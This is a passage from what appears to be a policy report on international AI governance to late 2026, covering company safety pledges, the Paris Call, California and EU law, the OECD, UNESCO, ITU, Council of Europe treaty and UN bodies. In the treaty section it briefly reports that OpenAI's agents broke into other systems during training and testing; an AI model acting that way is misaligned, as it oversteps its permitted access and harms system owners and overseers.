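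A body of this kind could ease the fear behind OpenAI's 2025 clause about careless competitors, because companies would stop at the same points. It would need a way to deal with members that did not stop and developers that never joined. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in July 2023, five days after the White House commitments. Its purpose is to share safety research and good practice, and it has no authority to hold back a member's model.

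The companies had not announced the new body when they signed the accord. Their promise to meet regularly and set standards partly overlaps with that body's role, and also involves Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 government leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, at the Élysée Palace and by video. Six governments and ten companies supported the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at signing. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada also lists four civil society supporters, including LawZero, which is Yoshua Bengio's organisation, and SaferAI, the group behind the grading of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues.

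The Call is open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list, for a total of nine governments, but omits Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call.

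The developers' most concrete promise is to have mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Including those stages matters because, in the preceding year, models caused trouble before they were released. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Those qualifiers leave a company plenty of room to decline a test it dislikes.

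Governments, researchers and developers together promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public repository of testing methods and results. Much of the rest depends on individual countries.

| Subject | Promise in the Paris Call | Left to national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers comply strictly with standards that authorities set or recognise | Choosing the standards and supervising companies |
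| Damage | Governments recognise the need for clear rules on responsibility | Who pays, including when harm crosses a border |
| Incidents | Signatories work towards common categories and timely warnings | Whether reporting is compulsory |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | Setting up the channels and protecting those who use them |

The promise about safety standards is only as strict as the standards in each country. In the EU, developers of the largest models already have legal duties, so the promise adds little. In a country that has set or recognised no standards, there is nothing to comply with. A common international standard would have filled this gap, but the signatories went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents.

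Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call lacked means of enforcement, and that the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. No secretariat tracks who has kept which promise, and there is no penalty for breaking one. The published versions also differ slightly on how much the participants wanted. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas where participants considered tangible results urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word.

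### Did the promises displace binding rules?

Company commitments may have reduced the pressure on governments to adopt binding rules. A minister who has just announced a signed promise can tell voters that something has been done, and has less reason to take the political risk of pursuing a law or a treaty.

There is some evidence that company commitments took the place of binding rules. Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", a week before he announced the testing plan at Bletchley. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all just signed the Seoul commitments, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the 2026 accord, Trump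 promised never to "stifle" the technology, and his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

But all of this evidence has the same weakness. A government that does not want to regulate will prefer promises, so promises and missing laws will appear together even if neither causes the other. Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting duty in January 2025, 20 months before the accord, so the accord cannot be why he rejected it. The companies also had other reasons to oppose SB 1047, including its liability provisions and their preference for federal rules.

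The evidence that company commitments displaced binding rules is even weaker at the international level. The UN's Advisory Body did not cite company commitments as a reason for setting aside the proposed inspection agency. The commitments may have made states less interested without anyone recording it, but that is a guess.

### Did the promises become the law?

The other reading is that companies and governments used commitments to work out standards that legislators later made compulsory. The White House commitments of July 2023 support this reading, since the companies expected regulations to replace them. Seven companies promised in July to share safety information with the government, and three months later Biden's executive order turned a stricter version of that promise into a requirement for developers of the largest models to share their safety test results.

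California's SB 53 is the clearest link between company commitments and binding rules. In its opening findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting had to be mandatory because not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law also obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each company may still choose its own danger thresholds and rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

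The EU code of practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories must write a safety framework, define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not proceed with a model that exceeds it. These requirements closely follow the structure of the Seoul commitments. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the underlying duties in the AI Act still bind Meta. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet those duties.

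The companies' commitments supplied detail for the European law when officials had to turn a general duty to reduce risks into something a company could carry out, but they did not bring about the law itself. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments.

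If the best existing framework scores 35%, a law that only requires companies to do what they already do may keep the standard low. Legislators can avoid this by adding what the companies left out. The EU code, for example, requires firms to define acceptable risk in advance, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks weakest.

The documents available so far better support the claim that company promises prepared the way for laws, at least in California and Europe. But neither law created an international institution, and both apply only to companies that do business in those places, so promises can lead to laws without advancing the treaty that people had hoped for.

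### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Under both readings, a period of promises would come before any law, so the dates alone cannot show which is correct. The readings differ on what officials and companies would do during that period.

| Evidence | If promises displaced rules | If promises prepared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and minutes | Officials drop or delay a bill and cite a pledge as the reason | Officials copy parts of a pledge into a bill |
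| Comparison of similar governments | Those that relied on pledges legislate later | Those that relied on pledges legislate sooner |
| Lobbying | Companies oppose laws that require what they promised | Companies accept those laws and oppose only additions |
| Response to a failure | The government asks for another promise | The government turns the promise into a duty |

Internal documents would be the most valuable evidence, because they could show that a minister wanted a binding rule and gave it up after getting a pledge. No such documents are public for the main commitments. The lobbying record contains evidence both for and against the idea that pledges replaced rules, as OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 shows. Responses to the incidents of 2026 also differed. Washington asked the companies for new promises, while California legislators introduced stricter bills.

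A better test is due in early 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is the control of models and accountability for them. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline. If the task force then asks Congress to put the accord's four layers into law, that would support the view that promises prepare the way for rules. If it cites the companies' compliance as a reason not to change the law, that would be the first direct evidence that promises displace rules.

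## What existing international organisations took on

While governments were collecting promises from companies, long-established international organisations were adding AI to their work. By December 2026 they had revised principles, drafted a treaty, published reports from developers and held a worldwide conference, but none had gained the right to inspect companies that train frontier models.

### Why an existing body can act sooner

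A new international organisation usually needs a treaty. Governments have to agree on its powers, its headquarters and each member's share of the costs, and many parliaments then have to ratify the result. An existing organisation already has staff, a budget, regular meetings that ministers attend, and a mandate that officials can interpret broadly enough to cover a new subject. Its members can add AI to its programme by a vote or by consensus, without ratification.

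In September 2024, UN member states asked for a digital technology office "building on and incorporating" the work of the Secretary-General's existing technology envoy, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The office opened on 1 January 2025, with the envoy as its head.

An existing organisation can act quickly when it extends work its members have already agreed to, such as giving advice, holding meetings or writing voluntary standards. New powers over its members require their agreement again, which removes most of the advantage in speed.

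| Organisation | What it had before 2023 | What it has added | How it can hold members to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI principles | A new definition of AI, revised principles, a merger with the Global Partnership on AI, a questionnaire for companies | Publishing comparisons |
| G7 | Yearly summits | The Hiroshima code of conduct | Public statements |
| UNESCO | A recommendation on AI ethics | Tools with which governments assess themselves | Periodic reports from states |
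| ITU | Technical standards and AI summits | A governance dialogue, work on benchmarks, a commission of leaders and executives | None for AI |
| Council of Europe | Human rights treaties and a draft AI convention | The finished Framework Convention | Reports and national oversight, once the treaty is in force |
| UN Secretariat | A technology envoy | A digital office and the Global Dialogue | None |

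### The OECD and the G7

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019. They are general statements that a government can support without changing a law, for instance that AI should be transparent, secure and accountable. The members revised them in May 2024, and the new version says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also says more about false information and environmental costs.

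The OECD's most influential contribution may turn out to be its definition of an AI system. In November 2023 its members agreed on a new one, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe's treaty text (2024) uses almost the same words, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. Rules written in different places therefore apply to roughly the same systems, and governments achieved this without needing a new organisation.

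In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI. The combined partnership began with 44 countries, including India and Brazil, which are not OECD members. China is not a member. The merger made the Global Partnership, a remnant of the panel that France and Canada had planned in 2018, a programme within the OECD.

The G7 is a partial exception to the argument about speed because it has no secretariat. The country that chairs it each year prepares the meetings and largely sets the agenda. The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code within months in 2023 because only seven leaders needed to agree, but it then relied on the OECD to collect companies' reports.

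The chair's influence also means that a subject can drop off the agenda as quickly as it arrived. In May 2026 the reporting system for the Hiroshima code was updated alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the leaders met at Évian in France a month later, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Their main agreement on AI concerned protecting children and included chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

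### UNESCO and the ITU

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. The Recommendation, UNESCO's main AI text, came a year before ChatGPT. The United States was not a member in 2021 and did not adopt the text after rejoining in 2023.

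Since then UNESCO has concentrated on helping governments apply the Recommendation. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) single out two tools in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to look for gaps in their own institutions and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine the likely effects of an AI system. Both are probably most useful to countries that buy AI from abroad and have few specialists of their own. They have little influence on how AI companies train new models.

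The ITU has run "AI for Good" summits since 2017 and later added an AI Governance Dialogue. It organised the second dialogue, in July 2025, with 53 UN entities (Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025)). The organisers reported more than 9,000 participants, up from 1,500 the year before, and said that 76% came from developing countries (Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025)).

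Some of the ITU's technical work is closer to frontier AI. One of its standards groups works on benchmarks, and a workshop at the July 2026 summit built on the group's results. But such ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.

In the same month, the ITU's secretary-general, the president of Rwanda and the head of the software company Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner and colleagues put its membership at about 44, including heads of state, heads of UN agencies and company executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. An inspection agency would have had to check some of these executives' companies, but the commission has a different purpose. At its first meeting, it gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

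### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the only treaty among these cases. Work on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law began before 2023. The organisation first explored the idea about five years before adopting the text in May 2024, and drafting took the last two of those years, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part.

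States that join must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must also provide for transparency, accountability and risk management, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

For other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

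There are three exemptions:

1. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
2. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
3. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

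Critics focused on the first two. SecurityWeek observed that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cited commentators who complained of loopholes and missing enforcement. For frontier AI, the research exemption matters at least as much, because OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing in 2026. A lawyer could argue that such tests threaten people's rights and so fall under the treaty, but the drafters left that to be decided case by case.

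The states are mainly responsible for enforcement. Each must set up an independent body with the powers and expertise to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

None of this has happened yet, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards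 the five but not the three.

Once enough signatories have ratified the treaty, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories had ratified the day after the register's October entry, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

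The Convention's slow progress supports the argument about ratification. Although the Council of Europe had an experienced secretariat and a suitable mandate, the Convention had only one ratification two years after the signing ceremony. UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation in a single session because it was not binding.

### The UN's digital office and the Global Dialogue

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) represents the UN on digital matters, organises discussions, advises the UN's leadership, coordinates UN agencies and follows up on the Global Digital Compact. It took over from the envoy's office, which had nine staff and two vacancies in November 2024. That office had relied on donations, which totalled about $5.3 million over nearly four years. The largest donors were the European Union and a private foundation.

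Guterres asked for $2.7 million for the UN's new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies for 2025. He wanted to move six donor-funded posts to the regular budget and create ten new ones. In *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the UN's advisory committee on budgets supported moving the six posts but opposed creating any of the new ones. It wanted a clearer account of existing coordination groups so that the office would not duplicate them. The General Assembly's budget committee followed that advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

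The UN General Assembly allowed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance up to two days a year, alongside other UN meetings, and asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Like the UN scientific panel, which the same resolution created, the Dialogue excludes military AI. Its stated aims are to help AI contribute to development and to close digital divides, and safety is one of several subjects it covers.

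The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, though some accounts say all 193 member states took part. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

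The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments' immediate difficulty is a lack of computers, data and trained people, and they want the UN to help with that. An inspectorate for a handful of American and Chinese companies would not supply any of these.

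The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summed up four areas of "emerging convergence" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*):

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout a system's life.
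- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these points, and they commit nobody to anything. At the meeting, Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a network for training, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. That would go further than the Geneva summary, which the co-chairs wrote themselves. The Dialogue's future after that is uncertain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its mandate when it reviews the Compact.

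### A regime complex

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions in which none has authority over the others. The usual example is climate policy, which includes UN treaties, the IPCC, several funds, the World Bank, the G20 and networks of cities.

The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2024 that AI would get a regime complex too, because the problems were too varied and the great powers too divided for one institution. It saw three advantages. Different bodies could work on science, standards and military uses at the same time. Governments could include every country on some questions and only a few capable ones on others. Work could begin with non-binding agreements, without waiting years for treaties.

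The paper also described two drawbacks. With nobody to coordinate them, the bodies may duplicate each other's work, leave gaps and make it hard to hold any government responsible. Rival powers may also take each question to whichever forum suits them, or set up a competing one.

This forecast has held up well, including the drawbacks it described. In the second week of July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society, with many of the same agencies involved. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. The United States was building its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June.

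At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was that of an orchestra conductor. ODET formally has part of that role within the UN system, but member states gave it only six regular posts, and it has no authority over the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe.

### Did these bodies capture the window?

Established organisations benefit from taking on new subjects, which bring attention, staff and donations. In 2023 they may therefore have taken up the interest and money that a new AI agency would have needed. Evidence that they lobbied against such an agency, claimed its functions or diverted its money would support this claim.

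Lobbying would be the most damaging evidence, but officials would do most of it in private conversations with diplomats, so it is hard to tell from published documents how much took place. The Biden administration's April 2024 paper favoured existing UN agencies, but a government can prefer them because it has more influence there or because it wants less regulation.

The ITU and UNESCO have clearly secured a place in convening and coordinating international work on AI. Since 2020 they have provided the secretariat for the UN's internal working group on AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offers the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" from the agency's own dialogue as input for the UN's dialogue. UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the heads of both agencies on the podium beside Guterres in Geneva. None of these activities amounts to a claim to inspect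 companies, which was the central function of the proposed agency.

The charge is weakest on **diverted money**, because the sums were so small. The $2.7 million Guterres wanted for his digital office is less than 1% of the IAEA's regular budget. A year after the dispute over ten posts, the General Assembly approved a UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025. It largely followed Guterres's proposal, which included cutting almost 19% of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

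The strongest evidence against capture is that no state seems to have been ready to pay for an inspection agency. Members who objected to funding ten officials were very unlikely to finance hundreds of inspectors. However, the budget experts opposed the posts partly because other UN bodies already coordinated digital work, so existing bodies were a small obstacle to a new one. The decision also came in December 2024, after the interest of 2023 had faded, so it does not show what governments would have paid a year earlier.

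China's organisation also shows that some states were willing to found a new body. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. China presents it as a way to help countries develop and use AI, so its creation does not suggest that states had an unstated wish for inspectors.

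On this evidence, the existing bodies made it easier for governments to do without the proposed agency, but they did not replace it. A minister who did not want an inspectorate could say that the work was under way at the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU, and the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had already promised to cooperate through "existing international fora". But these bodies neither asked for the power to inspect nor received money meant for the agency.

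### The case for using existing agencies, and its limit

*Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay based on a letter to the UN's technology envoy, makes the case for using existing agencies. Ryan Nabil, a technology policy researcher at an American taxpayers' foundation, argues there that AI causes different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights law, and poor countries' lack of computing power for development policy. A single agency would need expertise in all three and would take on the political disputes of each. Existing agencies already know their fields, and poorer countries are already members.

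Nabil wanted the UN to start with civilian uses and voluntary frameworks, where agreement was more likely. He pointed to the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Although it was not binding and covered a single subject, five countries voted against it and eight abstained. He expected governments to have more trouble agreeing on an agency for AI in general.

This is a good argument against a single agency for every use of AI, and most of what existing bodies have done since 2023 fits it. But it does not address the narrower proposal by OpenAI's founders, which covered only the most powerful systems. No existing agency specialises in those systems. A health or telecommunications agency encounters a frontier model when somebody uses it in a hospital or a network, after the developer has trained and released it.

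None of the bodies in this section can enter a data centre, demand a model's files or stop a training run. The OECD publishes what companies choose to report, and the ITU invites executives onto a commission. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) signed a voluntary cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights. An inspection power would need the consent of the states whose companies it covered, most likely in a treaty. An existing organisation would find that consent no easier to obtain than a new one. Nabil himself accepted that some problems might eventually need new institutions.

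### Scoring the functions

Several functions in Maas and Villalobos's classification of the 2023 proposals fell mainly to existing bodies. This section covers only those bodies' work.

| Function | Performed by existing bodies? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Political consensus and norm-setting | Yes: the OECD, G7 and UNESCO texts, and the Global Dialogue | **Adopted in part** |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Partly: a shared definition and reporting format, and a treaty not yet in force | **Replaced by something weaker** |
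| Monitoring and enforcement | No: companies' own reports | **Replaced by something weaker** |
| Emergency response | No: the OECD has common categories for incidents, but nobody coordinates a response | **Not adopted** |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Partly: advice, training and a newly announced fund | **Replaced by something weaker** |

Norm-setting scores highest because it suits organisations that work by discussion. It falls short of "adopted" because there are few forums in which the United States and China both take part fully, and because the Dialogue has almost no money of its own. The Dialogue's link to the 2023 debate is well documented, since the Advisory Body recommended a regular policy dialogue of this kind.

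The proposals modelled on Gavi would have bought AI systems or computing power for countries that could not afford them, whereas UNESCO and the ITU mostly offer advice and training. The score for access could be the first to change, to "adopted in part", if the Global Fund for AI attracts substantial contributions.

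## Why the panel advanced while the agency and the treaties stalled

By December 2026 the UN's scientific panel had published two assessments, while the inspection agency had no draft statute. No government had proposed a compute cap, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights was not in force. There are six plausible explanations for the difference, all based on the premise that the panel was quick and the agency slow, which is only partly true.

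### How long the older institutions took

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. CERN took longer, from the physicist Louis de Broglie's call for a European laboratory in December 1949 to the founding convention's entry into force in September 1954. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the IPCC to a compromise among American officials in 1986. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, passed the key resolution by June 1987, and the panel first met in November 1988.

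| Body | First proposed | Founding text agreed | Began work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| IPCC | 1986 | June 1987 | November 1988 | About 2 years |
| International AI Safety Report | October 2023 | November 2023 | May 2024 (interim report) | 7 months |
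| UN panel on AI | October 2023 | August 2025 | March 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Council of Europe convention | 2019 | May 2024 | Not in force | About 7 years so far |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | Still settling its leadership in August 2026 | Over a year |
| AI inspection agency | May 2023 | None | None | 3 years 6 months so far |

The convention's starting date is the year a committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*.

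The UN panel took about as long to convene as the IPCC had, but it produced its first report less than four months after its first meeting, compared with 21 months for the IPCC. Only the International AI Safety Report started quickly. It needed a host government and willing experts, but no vote.

These figures depend on the starting date. The UN panel took almost eight years if the count begins with the French and Canadian plan of 2018. The IAEA took 11 years if the count begins with the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal for a UN authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected that plan.

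It is therefore not unusual that no AI agency existed 42 months after OpenAI's founders published their post, but it is unusual that nobody had begun to negotiate a statute for one. Governments approved the IAEA's statute 34 months after Eisenhower's speech.

International agencies can also take years to start work or gain important powers after states agree on their founding texts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave inspectors the right to check all the nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, more than 14 years after the speech. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the International Maritime Organization opened in 1958, ten years after states agreed on its convention. Its counterpart for aviation took about three years.

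Any explanation has to account for one exception, China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July 2025, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates the signing to 16 July 2026, less than a year later. By August WAICO had 37 members, 13 of them African, as well as a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out.

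SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's three priorities: building skills and access in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. None involves inspections. States could evidently still found an intergovernmental organisation for AI quickly, so the question is why they did not found one with power over developers.

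### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A panel costs states little sovereignty | The less a body can demand of its members, the further it gets |
| A panel needs no verification | Proposals stall when members would have to check on each other |
| A General Assembly majority can create a panel | Bodies advance if they can work without the United States or China |
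| The panel had a template and a sponsor with a deadline | Proposals advance when someone has a model to copy and a date to meet |
| Governments disagreed about the risk | They agree to study it first, and accept duties as their views converge |
| Rivalry and changes of government closed the way to binding deals | Binding deals fail while the great powers compete, and their prospects worsen when a less willing government takes office |

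### Sovereignty and verification

Political scientists have studied when states give an international body real control. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats each institution's design as the states' deliberate answer to a particular problem. It describes an institution by its membership, scope, centralisation, flexibility and the control that members have over its decisions. It explains those features by how many states take part, how much they disagree over who gains, how tempted they are to cheat, and how uncertain they are.

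Two of their conjectures conflict when applied to frontier AI. States that cannot foresee the consequences of an agreement should want flexible terms and more control for themselves. But when cheating is tempting, they should want a stronger central body, because otherwise the agreement is worth little. Governments considering an AI inspectorate faced both conditions. A panel avoids this conflict because a government cannot cheat on an assessment.

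The framework explains the shape of institutions that states have decided to create, and the case studies published with it mostly test it on such institutions. It is much less useful for explaining proposals that never reached negotiations.

Sovereignty accounts well for the contrast between the panel and the agency, but less well for the United States' vote against a panel it was free to ignore. The history of the IPCC helps explain that vote. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the climate panel's early years, suggests that Washington wanted an intergovernmental body to gain more control over the process, and also mentions Washington's distrust of the existing expert group. American officials also worried that Mostafa Tolba, the ambitious head of the UN Environment Programme, would dominate climate policy as he had dominated the ozone negotiations.

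The American government saw a panel as a loss of control in 2026, although in 1987 a panel had been a means of keeping it. The difference may be that governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but have no such say over the UN panel's reports. The American vote makes more sense if sovereignty includes influence over what counts as an official fact.

Outside the EU's own programmes, no group of states built a shared laboratory. Yet a government that joins an open research centre gives up hardly any authority at home, though it does give up money and perhaps some prestige.

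The verification explanation does not fit the same laboratory well, because an open research centre needs no inspectors. High costs, scarce staff and the wish to keep computers within national borders were enough to stop it. Verification better explains why compute caps stalled, since a state that stops training large models has to know that its rivals have stopped too.

Verification was probably not the immediate obstacle even for the inspection agency, since the Advisory Body gave other reasons for setting the agency aside. An unsolved verification problem is a good reason for rivals not to rely on a treaty, but it has not always kept them from negotiating one. The founders of the IAEA did not wait for a complete inspection system, and in 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons without any system of checks.

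### Votes, templates and deadlines

No state asked for a vote when the General Assembly founded the UN panel in August 2025. Six months later, a majority in the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American opposition. That appointment makes the panel the best case for majority rule, but the majority was protecting a decision that every state had already accepted.

The General Assembly could also have created an inspection office by majority vote, since the UN Charter lets it set up subsidiary bodies by resolution. But it could not have given that office the right to enter an American or Chinese data centre. The panel works from published research and company disclosures, so it can continue without either government's approval. Not needing that approval seems more important than the voting rule, because the International AI Safety Report and WAICO never needed an Assembly vote and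 can also operate without the United States.

The **template** is the weakest of the six explanations. The IAEA and CERN were at least as famous as the IPCC, yet their example produced no AI inspection agency or worldwide AI laboratory. France and Canada had the IPCC to copy in 2018, but their plan became something looser. *International AI Institutions* reports the objection that the IPCC model did not fit AI, because climate scientists had worked on international assessments for nearly twenty years before governments made the process official, and AI had no such foundation. This lack of earlier work may weaken the panel's authority, but it did not prevent the panel's founding.

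Having a **sponsor with a deadline** explains more. Rishi Sunak had a summit to prepare, and Guterres had a meeting of world leaders in September 2024 where he could present his advisers' recommendations. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at Shanghai's annual AI conference in 2025, and the signing took place on the eve of the next one. Well-known people favored the inspection agency, but none of them had committed to drafting a proposal by a set date.

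Sponsorship does not guarantee that the result resembles the proposal. Ursula von der Leyen backed a laboratory like CERN, but the result was a grant programme for European scientists. Guterres's call in November 2026 for a global framework within a year will lose its sponsor when his term ends on 31 December, unless his successor or a group of governments takes it up. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

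### Disagreement about the risk

The IPCC's origins support the idea that governments commission studies when they cannot agree on policy. In 1983, the US National Research Council stressed uncertainty and advised waiting, while the Environmental Protection Agency described potentially catastrophic warming. When Tolba wrote to the US secretary of state to urge action, US agencies could not agree on what to say about policy, so they compromised by recommending an intergovernmental assessment.

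At the Bletchley summit, too, governments with very different views of extinction risk agreed to commission a report. But disagreement can also lead a government to reject a study. The American delegation of 2026 did not want more UN assessment of a danger it considered exaggerated or best handled at home. The Biden administration, though more worried about frontier AI, had also doubted that a UN panel could reach consensus.

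Agrawala argues that by 1985 the science of climate change was at least as strong as the science of ozone depletion, and probably much stronger than the science of acid rain had been in 1979. Yet governments signed conventions on acid rain in 1979 and ozone in 1985, and none on climate until 1992. The problems differed more in the cost of solving them than in how well governments understood them. Serious action on climate meant rebuilding the energy systems on which most economies depended. Influential governments had also backed conventions on acid rain and ozone before those treaties were negotiated, but in 1985 no such government backed one on climate.

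Frontier AI is closer to climate in this respect, because limits would fall on an industry that the United States and China both count on for growth and military strength. More agreement about the danger would help, but it would not necessarily lead to a treaty.

### Rivalry and changes of government

Trump's return to office in January 2025 came too late to explain why the inspection agency stalled, since the Advisory Body had put the idea aside by March 2024. It better explains later events, including the revoked reporting rule and the vote against the panel.

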